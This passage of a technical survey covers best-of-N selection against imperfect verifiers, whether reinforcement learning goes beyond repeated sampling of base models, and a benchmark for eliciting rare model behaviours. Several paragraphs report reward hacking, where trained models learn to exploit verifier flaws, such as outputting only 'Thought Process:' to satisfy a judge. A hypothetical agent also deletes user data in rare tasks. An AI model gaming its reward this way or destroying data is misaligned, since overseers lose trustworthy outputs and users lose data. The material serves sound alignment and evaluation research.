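with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. The curve for best-of-N is a parabola, so it falls back to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the divergence. If the gold score peaked at 32 draws (2.5 nats), 60,000 draws (10 nats) would give responses no better than a single draw.

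Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-N sampling using data up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws. The gold reward declined more slowly with larger proxy reward models, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The models are old, and the gold reward was itself a neural network, so the exact curves may not carry over to human judgments of current systems. The tested range is also short for rare behaviors, since a behavior with a base probability of one in a million is 13.8 nats away.

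Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring of many responses is often one whose quality the reward model overestimates. They prove that, under mild conditions, the expected true reward of best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows.

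A single turning point makes the best N easy to find, given the true quality of some sample responses. For a one-in-a-million behavior, almost none of those samples would show it, so they would be little help in locating the turning point.

### Limits on any selection method

Huang and colleagues examine how well any method can do with an imperfect reward model. They measure its error $\varepsilon^2$ as the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the base model's responses. The regret is how far the expected true reward falls short of a chosen comparison policy. If $C$ is that policy's coverage coefficient, then for every algorithm there is a case with regret of at least

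$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

When the comparison policy is the base model restricted to hits, $C$ is $1/p$. For a verifier that accepts all hits, $\varepsilon^2$ is about $f$, so the bound becomes $\tfrac14\sqrt{f/p}$. If $f$ is a hundredth of $p$, the regret can be at least 2.5 percentage points. As $f$ approaches $p$, the reward model guarantees little. This is the same condition as in the false-positive calculation, and here it applies to every selection method.

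Best-of-N does not always reach this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls with N because good responses become more likely to appear. The second rises because more draws turn up more of the rare responses that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose it gives the highest score to a kind of wrong response that the base model writes once in 10,000 draws. Best-of-10 returns one about 0.1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so at least 63% of the time if no correct response scores as high. Beyond a critical N, more draws do more harm than good. Even with the best N, the guarantee is only about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. If $C\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, this cube root is 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for the square root.

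Huang and colleagues propose a more pessimistic method that does reach the limit. It aims for a distribution that multiplies the base probability of each response by

$$\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The method draws N responses to estimate $\lambda$, then accepts each response with a probability proportional to this factor. For scores between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely, however large N is. With $\beta = 0.01$, the overrated responses in the example appear at most about 1% of the time.

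The cap also applies to hits. With $\beta = 0.01$, a one-in-a-million behavior appears at most once in 10,000 responses. Making it common would take a $\beta$ of about a millionth, which would be too small to limit the overrated responses. Pessimism keeps extra draws from making the result much worse, but it cannot find a rare hit that the reward model does not distinguish from more common mistakes.

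Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the GSM8K word problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and a budget of 8,192 draws. The changes in accuracy below are in percent relative to a single draw, with the reward models listed in order of size.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

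With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 draws gave worse answers than taking one draw. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did about as well as the pessimistic method. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-N did this well because each answer is either right or wrong. They prove a stronger guarantee for such cases, under which best-of-N is nearly optimal if N is well chosen.

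### Win rates and score tails

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N by changing two assumptions. They judge a method by its win rate against the base model instead of its expected reward, and they measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two typical responses instead of by squared error. Both changes suit chat systems, where developers usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons and a true numerical reward may not exist. Under these assumptions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can do much worse.

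Drawing too many responses still causes harm. The remedy is to draw $N$ responses and return a random one from the top $1/M$, with $M$ fixed in advance. Like Taylor's quantilizer, this makes no response more than about $M$ times as likely as it is under the model, and drawing more responses no longer increases the harm.

The new assumptions do not help with rare behaviors. As Sriraman and Block observe, errors on a small set of improbable responses hardly affect the win rate, and a rare target is such a set. For a target that each response either hits or misses, $M$ has to be about $1/p$. Their bound then contains the term $f/p$, so the false-positive rate must again be well below $p$.

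*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) keeps expected reward and squared error but adds an assumption about how the scores are distributed near their maximum. In their analysis, pessimism works better when many responses score close to the maximum (which they call a heavy tail), because aggressive selection then tends to pick responses that the reward model overrates. When very high scores are rare, an approach close to best-of-N works better, since a cautious method would barely raise the chance of picking one of the few outstanding responses. Their method estimates the tail for each prompt from the highest scores and adjusts its caution accordingly.

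In tests with up to 1,024 draws on math problems, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, the true reward from best-of-N often fell as N grew, and the pessimistic method stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic one and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N. Hsu and colleagues caution that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can fail if the scores form several clusters.

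The estimate uses only the reward model's scores, so it does not distinguish hits from mistakes among the few highest-scoring samples. High scores are rare when the target is rare, which would usually seem to justify selecting more aggressively. But if mistakes are a thousand times as common as hits, selecting more aggressively mostly returns mistakes.

### Training against the same verifier

Training uses the same verifier, but errors affect it differently. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models reinforcement learning with a verifier whose errors are random and finds that the outcome depends on

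$$J = \tau - f.$$

The model learns if $J$ is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier, and wrong responses take over if $J$ is negative. The sign of $J$ does not depend on $p$. The verifier that accepts every hit and one miss in a thousand has a $J$ of 0.999, so training can succeed with it even though 99.9% of the responses it initially accepts are misses.

With a penalty $\beta$ of 0.05, the optimal solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{20r}$, where $r$ is the response's average reward, and then rescales. If the false positives are purely random, responses that show the behavior have an average reward of 1 and all others have 0.001. A one-in-a-million behavior then makes up 99.8% of the output, because training averages over many verdicts, whereas selection relies on one.

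Suppose instead that the false positives all share some feature, such as a particular opening phrase. They also receive a reward of 1, so training multiplies their probability by the same factor as that of the hits. The false positives therefore stay a thousand times as common as the hits, and hits make up only 0.1% of the output, which is also the highest share that selection can reach.

Experiments support the distinction, although their targets were far from rare. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, and to 76% when none were. In another, accuracy was 0.6% with a verifier that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When a trigger fooled the verifier only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. With one language-model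 judge, 94% of a model's outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

Whether a model learns such a trick depends partly on how often the trick appears in its samples. If the base model triggers a flaw in the verifier once in a thousand draws and produces the rare target once in a million, the flaw will earn rewards long before the target does. Not every flaw spreads, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems with incomplete tests and found that false positives did not become more common overall, though close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

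With learned reward models, training has no clear advantage over repeated sampling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N had similar gold scores at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. A KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given divergence and worked much like early stopping.

Training also changes the responses the verifier has to judge. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers can retest and repair the verifier during training, but to do so they need another way to recognize the wrong responses it accepts.

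### Which limit comes first

With $N$ draws, a user can expect to find behaviors with base probabilities down to about $1/N$. A verifier with false-positive rate $f$ can identify behaviors only if their base probability is well above $f$, so verifier error is the tighter limit once $N$ exceeds about $1/f$. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the chance of success by at most $Nf$, so they hardly matter while $N$ is far below $1/f$.

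$1/f$ is two or three draws for the language-model judges in the table and 50 for the math reward model. For the unit tests, it ranges from about three for GPT-4o to 67 for Vicuna-7B. Each of these verifiers fails long before a user could sample a one-in-a-million behavior. Thorough tests can raise the limit much higher, but only for the problems they cover.

General reward models have no fixed $f$, because the score a response must beat in best-of-N rises as more responses are drawn. On GSM8K, the weakest of the four tested made results worse at 8,192 draws, while the strongest still improved them. Correct answers were common in these experiments, so the results do not show that any of the four could pick out a very rare one.

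When a proof checker is used on a correctly stated theorem, the number of draws limits selection before verifier errors do. A checker that compares final answers is nearly as reliable if only the answer matters. The number of draws is also the first limit in search guided by a process verifier, provided an exact checker makes the final decision, because the process verifier's errors then waste computation but do not let a false proof through.

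## Whether trained models do what repeated sampling of the base model cannot

When an exact checker exists, researchers can test what training adds by drawing the same number of responses from a base model and its trained version and counting the problems each solves. They have mostly run this test on models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns from its own responses, scored by an automatic verifier. Unlimited draws from the base model would eventually produce anything its trained version writes, so the useful question is whether training makes common any behaviors that the base model would not produce in a few thousand draws.

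### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on math, programming and questions about images. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. In math, they drew 128 responses per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems. The trained models were ahead with one draw per problem, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of draws. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 draws.

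The gap widened as training continued. These are the percentages of competition math problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at different stages of one run.

| Training steps | Training problems, one draw | Training problems, 256 draws | New problems, one draw | New problems, 256 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
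| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

This training helps a great deal if you draw only one answer per problem, but the base model would do slightly better if you had 256 draws per problem and a perfect checker.

The trained models also solved few problems that the base models did not. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Of about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model did not solve.

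Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in trained models already exists in the base model's distribution. As further evidence, they measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses to two AIME problems. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it was as low for these responses as for those the base model tends to write. This evidence is weaker than the counts, because an average over tokens can hide a rare step. If the base model's probability for one token in a 1,000-token response drops from nearly 1 to one in a million and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises by only 1.4%, but sampling that response takes about a million times as many draws.

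By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the stronger model's written reasoning) solved many more problems than its base model at every number of draws. The new solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, so the smaller model did not have to find them by sampling.

### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses may inflate these results, as with Pythia-160M's score on math problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Guessing also helps the base model more than the trained model, because the base model's answers vary more.

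Yue and colleagues checked this by reading responses to problems that the models solved, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. On grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Among the hard problems that remained, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

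These checks are small, and their standard of soundness was not very strict. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct, and one of them reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other. The method is right, but a strict proof checker would have rejected the solution.

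The programming results are better evidence against the objection, because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a guess. The base models overtook the trained ones on programming problems too.

### Questions gained and lost

A net loss can hide gains on some questions, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted gains and losses separately in *The Invisible Leash*. They mainly studied ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning runs. ProRL's developers had reported that it expands what a model can solve, and four of them co-wrote this less favorable study.

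The second version of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Draws per question ranged from about a thousand to 8,192. Of the 48 questions that only the ProRL model solved, 39 were outside math, in areas such as science, programming and factual questions.

Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier ProRL model on automatically generated puzzles, with up to 16,384 draws per question. The table gives the percentage solved with one draw and with the most draws they report for each puzzle.

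| Puzzle | Base, one draw | ProRL, one draw | Largest number of draws | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, hard version | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Moving boxes to targets | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |
| Counting legs | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

On hard graph coloring, training produced no solutions that repeated sampling of the base model could not find, but it greatly reduced the number of samples needed. One sample from ProRL did as well as between 512 and 1,024 samples from the base model, and on the 20-vertex version it did as well as nearly 4,096. A user with many such puzzles would prefer the trained model, even though the base model can solve most of them with enough samples.

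Part of the apparent gain in such tests can come from formatting. The base model often wrote answers in a format the puzzle's checker rejected, while ProRL had learned the expected format from training on these puzzles. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and the answer extraction to remove most of this difference. With the original checker, the base model's correct answers would have looked much rarer.

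To see whether losses are unavoidable, they also trained a 7-billion-parameter math model in two ways on the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced no net loss on any of six benchmarks at 256 draws, while reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, produced a net loss on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model led 41% to 36% with one draw. With 256 draws it solved 55% of the problems, compared with 67% for the fine-tuned model and 63% for the base model.

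### Why training loses solutions

The ideal solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning would not lose any questions, because it makes every hit more likely by the same factor. The losses must therefore come from how developers train in practice.

In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of rare correct methods to the small groups of responses used for each update. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 1% of its responses use a rare method that also works. With groups of eight, about 92% of groups lead to an update but contain no example of the rare method. Such an update tends to move probability toward the correct responses in the group and away from other responses, including those that use the rare method. The success rate on this problem still rises, but the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a problem that only the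 rare method can solve may become harder.

Their remedy gives less weight to problems that most attempts in the group solved. With groups of eight and no additional sampling, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@256 in math from 64.1% to 70.3%. At least part of the loss therefore comes from a fixable defect in common training recipes.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 does not show that a model learned nothing new. A model that succeeds on one draw in eight almost certainly succeeds within 256 draws, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can still narrow the model's responses. In their main run, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to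 70.6%. Early in the run, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though more problems went from solved to unsolved.

Updating the model only on problems with no success in eight draws raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Eight misses in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, so the model may already have been able to solve these problems some of the time. Learning from failures lowers the probability of wrong responses, which helps when right ones make up several percent of the remaining responses. For a one-in-a-million behavior, it would mostly replace one wrong response with another.

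### What a run of failures can show

If a base model fails a question in all 8,192 attempts, its probability of answering correctly on each attempt is below 0.00037 with 95% confidence. A correct answer would therefore take more than about 2,700 samples on average, but the probability could still be one in 10,000 or one in a billion. That difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to draw more samples.

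Chance also produces gains and losses. If the base model has a one in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each draw, a run of 8,192 draws solves it 63% of the time. If one ran the same model twice and treated the second run as a trained model, the question would count as gained 23% of the time and as lost 23% of the time. Chance would make gains and losses about equal, so it cannot explain ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains, but it could explain many of the 48 gains. One of the 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues tested had 16 gains and 23 losses, a difference that chance could easily produce.

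Wu and colleagues' counts of the questions gained by training don't distinguish those the trained model solves often from those it solves rarely. If the base model misses a question 8,192 times and the trained model solves it in half its draws, training has made success at least 1,300 times as likely. If the trained model also solves it only once in 8,192 draws, training may not have changed the chance of success.

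These experiments also do not sample from the full base model. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.6 and used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability at each step. These settings are sensible for ordinary use, since base models write worse text at high temperatures, but a rare correct response that needs even one excluded token will never appear, however many draws one makes.

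The base model's chance of solving a problem also depends on the prompt. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Knows Another Way* that a model's attempts at a problem tend to follow one strategy, and that after a group of attempts fails, asking for a different strategy works more often than sampling again. Their training method, built around such instructions, recovered 26% of initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for GRPO. The base model is therefore much more likely to solve some problems that look out of reach if it is given another prompt. Comparing the trained and base models using a single fixed prompt for each problem can overstate what training added.

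### From no successes to nearly all

The best evidence that training can go further than repeated sampling of the base model comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wanted tasks that no model could have seen, so they adapted an old puzzle game, Manufactoria, into a small programming language with its own syntax. The programs sort robots by the colored tape each robot carries. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

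A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 samples per puzzle. Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward did not help, because a group of samples with no correct program gives no training signal. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This got training started, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

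Training then continued from this partly trained model, switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the model passed all the tests in less than 1% of attempts. Its success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved nearly all the test puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same pattern.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking (sudden generalization after a long period without visible progress) and describe it as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. But the plateau before the jump may simply have been steady progress too small to see. In the simple log-odds model of training used earlier, the success rate $p$ grows at a speed proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, so going from 0.01% to 1% takes about 90 times as long as going from 1% to 50%. Each step drew 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce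 a hit every 13 steps or so, and these hits could slowly build on each other.

The result contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable at what it already does fairly often. The base model had no successes in 12,800 draws, so its average probability of success on these puzzles was below about one in 4,300. By the $Np$ bound, matching a single draw from the trained model would take thousands of base-model draws per puzzle, and possibly far more.

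The result also supports the view that training needs information beyond the pass-or-fail reward when hits are very rare, since that reward failed until the test cases had supplied partial credit. A fair baseline for the trained model would be a search that uses the same partial scores, such as splitting, which is much stronger than 128 independent draws. Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little and then leveled off, and no program ever passed every test.

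Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only with the right puzzles. Sun and colleagues tried two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practice on pattern matching led to near-complete success on the target family, while practice on reading colors as binary numbers did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that problems a model never solves require some external structure first.

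Another experiment tested how far a new skill generalizes. The same 4-billion-parameter model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls, training separately on rotating boxes, moving boxes, gravity and other features. It then succeeded 60% to 70% of the time on several unseen combinations of these features, where it had almost always failed before. It still scored close to zero on special starting conditions that require a different kind of solution.

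### A few changed tokens

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, better sampling might do the same without training. Power sampling, which favors responses that are already likely under the base model, performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning in Karan and Du's tests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) and got a less encouraging result.

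Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO raised its success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling from the base model gave no consistent improvement. On the 2024 problems, the base model scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 9.6% with power sampling. On the 2025 problems, power sampling raised the score from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always taking the most likely token did just as well. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with power sampling on both years' problems. With power sampling, more responses got stuck in repetition or ended without an answer.

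On the easier MATH-500 problems, power sampling did help, by 2.4 percentage points for the smaller model, compared with 13.3 for reinforcement learning. This result conflicts less with Karan and Du's than it seems to, because lowering the temperature could produce most of the gain they reported over plain sampling, and Zhang and colleagues' baseline already used a temperature of 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in a response the trained model's advantage arises. They sampled each token from the base model, except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. At those positions, about 4% of the total, they used the trained model's most likely token.

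| How the response was written | Correct on AIME with one draw |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token where the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token where the two models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The base model recovered 90.5% of the gain from training when it took 4% of its tokens from the trained model. Just starting with "Alright", as the trained model habitually does, recovered about a third of the gain. The rest depended on good token choices later in the response. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's habit of pausing to check, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

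So few tokens can matter so much because the chances at each step multiply, as in the ten-step proof. A solution of several thousand tokens might have five points where the model has to make the right choice. If the base model does so 10% of the time at each, it succeeds once in 100,000 draws. If training raises each of the five chances to 90%, the model succeeds 59% of the time. Success is then 59,000 times as likely and takes far less sampling to find, though nearly every other token stays the same.

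The factor is even larger for one exact response. Where the models differ, the base model ranks another token higher, so it gives the trained model's choice a probability of at most one half. The mixed responses contain an average of about 250 tokens borrowed from the trained model. Using all of them makes a typical response at least $2^{250}$, or about $10^{75}$, times as likely as under the base model, a divergence of at least 173 nats.

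Almost none of this distance comes from getting the answer right. For a single problem, raising the success rate from 10% to 18% takes only about 0.03 nats if every correct answer becomes more likely by the same factor. Most of the borrowed tokens that Zhang and colleagues examined only changed the wording. The number of changed tokens and the trained model's KL divergence are therefore not good measures of how much sampling the training replaces. Measuring that requires the success rates before and after training.

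On these problems the saving was modest, since the base model was already right one time in ten. With 256 draws, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems. The mixture solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The mixture seems to have kept much of the base model's variety along with the trained model's better choices, but it needs more compute because both models have to run at every token. Zhang and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show whether training created any reasoning that the base model lacks.

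### Larger models and more of them

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the broadest survey so far, compares 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from. The released models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Yang divides each change in pass@1 on math and physics problems into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time.

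With tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from whether responses finished in time. With enough tokens to finish, the main change was that the trained models were right more often. Newly solved problems, minus those lost, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

This method calls a problem unsolved after only eight wrong answers, so it probably overstates new abilities. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, by drawing more responses or reading the solutions. Only about five (3.5%) still counted as evidence of a new ability. The main physics set could not have shown many new abilities, because it contained only problems that another base model solved at least sometimes. However, another 671 problems without this filter also showed little evidence of new abilities.

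In Yang's training run on an 8-billion-parameter model, training raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had first solved it, which agrees with the account of zero-signal groups. Supplying the physical setup of hard problems in five ways changed the model's behavior during training, but Yang could not show that it helped on new problems more than plain reinforcement learning did.

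All of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and it is hard to predict how the results change with scale. A larger model may produce more of the right first steps, which would give reinforcement learning more successful samples to reinforce, but it also leaves fewer unsolved problems for training to solve. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter base model solved every problem of the 2025 AIME within 4,096 draws, so training could not increase the number solved. On Minerva, base models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters all stopped at 71.7%, which suggests that many of the remaining questions have flaws or overly strict grading that training cannot fix.

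The choice of training problems also limits the evidence. Most of the released models were trained on large mixtures of math problems, in which any one very hard problem appears only occasionally. Sun and colleagues generated about 350,000 programs for 742 closely related puzzles before the jump, and their run used 16 high-end processors for roughly three days per 1,000 steps. They argue that averages over mixed benchmarks hide such cases, and recommend reporting separately on the problems a model has never solved. A developer who cares about one rare behavior also has a narrow target and a reason to keep training on it, so the small gains in the broad surveys may understate what focused training can do.

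## What it costs in practice to reproduce a rare behavior

A count of solved problems gives every hit equal weight, which makes sense for proofs and programs. But people who study a model's failures often need the hits that the base model itself would write, in the proportions in which it would write them. Repeated sampling produces exactly these hits, taking 1/p draws each on average. A new prompt, a steering vector or a fine-tuned copy of the model can produce hits in far fewer draws, but they may be of a different kind.

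### Any hit or a typical one

Suppose an AI agent deletes important data in one task out of a million. In 90% of these cases it mistakes the files for temporary ones during a cleanup, and in the other 10% it runs an openly destructive command. A tester then adds a line encouraging deletion to the prompt. The agent now runs the destructive command in half of all tasks, but the mistaken cleanups remain as rare as before. The tester soon has hundreds of examples of deletion, but almost none are the mistaken cleanups that users would mostly encounter.

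Whether the hits need to be typical depends on what they are for. A mathematician can use any valid proof, and a developer testing whether an alarm goes off when files are deleted can start with any deletion. But a developer needs typical hits to learn how a failure usually arises, to train the model against it, or to estimate how often it happens.

KL divergence can measure how typical the hits are. Let $\pi_B$ be the base model restricted to hits, as before, and let $q_B$ be the source that needs less compute per hit, restricted in the same way. The forward divergence $D(\pi_B \,\|\, q_B)$ measures coverage, because it is large when the source rarely produces hits that the base model would produce. The reverse divergence $D(q_B \,\|\, \pi_B)$ measures realism, because it is large when the source produces hits that the base model almost never would.

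If the new prompt changes only how common the two kinds of deletion are, the forward divergence is 11.6 nats and the reverse divergence is 2.3. The destructive commands are realistic, since the base model occasionally runs them, but they make up only a tenth of its failures. The reverse divergence can also be the larger one. If half of a source's hits are typical and half are a kind of gibberish found in one in $10^{20}$ of the base model's hits, the forward divergence is only 0.7 nats, but the reverse divergence is about 22.

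### A benchmark with a billion labeled responses

Computing the forward divergence requires typical hits. *PosteriorBench*, released in November 2026, obtained them by brute force. It took 20 short prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and drew 50 million responses to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to make this practical. No response was longer than 50 tokens. It then labeled all one billion responses for seven features that a text search can detect, including a swearword, a mention of goblins, a Chinese character, and the same word three times in a row. Each feature stands in for a broader kind of unwanted behavior.

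The benchmark has 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a feature, and their base probabilities range from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. In the rarest, the model has to mention ChatGPT while writing about a wrestling match, which it does about once in 100,000 responses.

For each task, a method starts with the base model and a function that labels responses as hits or misses. It uses these to build a sampler, which can be any system that generates responses, such as the base model with a special system prompt. At least 10% of the sampler's responses must be hits, and each response may take at most twice as much compute as an ordinary one. Plain rejection sampling reproduces the hits perfectly but exceeds the compute limit.

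The compute used to build the sampler is counted in inferences. Generating a response, computing its probability and taking a training step on it each count as one. The forward divergence is capped at 50 nats per response, so that a few hits to which the sampler gives almost no probability cannot determine the result. A sampler that does not meet the 10% threshold gets the same score as a program that always returns one prewritten hit, which is close to the worst possible score.

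### Prompts stop improving and training needs many hits

The developers had a language model write hundreds or thousands of candidate system prompts per task. The base model answered 16 times with each one, and a scoring rule picked the best prompt. This approach took little compute, but neither it nor steering improved much beyond about 100,000 inferences, and the divergences of both stayed high.

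In one example of high divergence, the base model is asked to "mention some major social networking tools" and names ChatGPT about once in 20,000 responses, typically in a list of AI tools. The table gives the results for several samplers and describes one hit from each.

| Sampler | Hit rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Example of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sampled hits | 40% | 2.6 | 2.6 | Lists ChatGPT among AI tools |
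| Prompt chosen for realism | 83% | 18.2 | 8.6 | Claims to be ChatGPT |
| Fixed instruction to mention ChatGPT | 70% | 22.0 | 25.6 | Attributes ChatGPT to Google DeepMind |
| Prompt chosen for its hit rate | 93% | 29.9 | 27.9 | Explains that ChatGPT is not a social network |

Steering produced no hits on this task. Across the benchmark, it passed the threshold on 12 tasks and failed on nine, and the outcome depended more on the type of behavior than on its rarity. It passed on every swearword task but on none of the goblin tasks. Even when it passed, its hits could be unrealistic. When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the steered model produced a swearword in the middle of gibberish, while the base model's hits explained the idiom and included a swearword in the explanation.

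Choosing the prompt with the highest hit rate gave the least typical hits. For a book review that had to contain an em dash, this rule picked a prompt that told the model to put dashes around its section headings. That prompt worked 99% of the time, but the reviews followed the template. A rule that estimates the reverse divergence picked a prompt asking for dashes within normal prose, which had a hit rate of 17% and about half the divergence in both directions. Drawing from a mixture of 16 prompts improved coverage further, and letting the base model help choose tokens improved both coverage and realism. Neither method removed the plateau.

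Fine-tuning did better than prompting, given enough compute. The simplest version draws responses from the base model, keeps those that show the behavior, and trains a copy of the model on them. It caught up with prompting after about a million inferences and was still improving at the largest budget, about four million. About three million of those inferences were used to draw responses. For the ChatGPT task, three million responses include about 150 that show the behavior.

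The fine-tuned copy needs 2.5 draws per hit on average, compared with 20,000 for the base model. But the 150 hits used to train it are already perfect samples of the behavior, so the training is useful only to someone who needs many more.

Part of the divergence comes from pushing the hit rate up to 10%. With about 500,000 inferences, fine-tuning gave average divergences of 10.0 nats forward and 17.2 reverse. Lowering the threshold to 1% and choosing earlier versions of the same models reduced these to 4.6 and 7.4. The typical hit rate fell from 24% to 8%, so each hit took about 13 draws instead of four. A user who can make the extra draws gets hits that are much more typical, without another training run.

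The benchmark also includes five training methods from earlier research. They sample from the model as it trains, so hits should become easier to find over time. Only one did better than plain fine-tuning with the same budget. Its realism was slightly better at its largest budget, but the difference could be due to chance.

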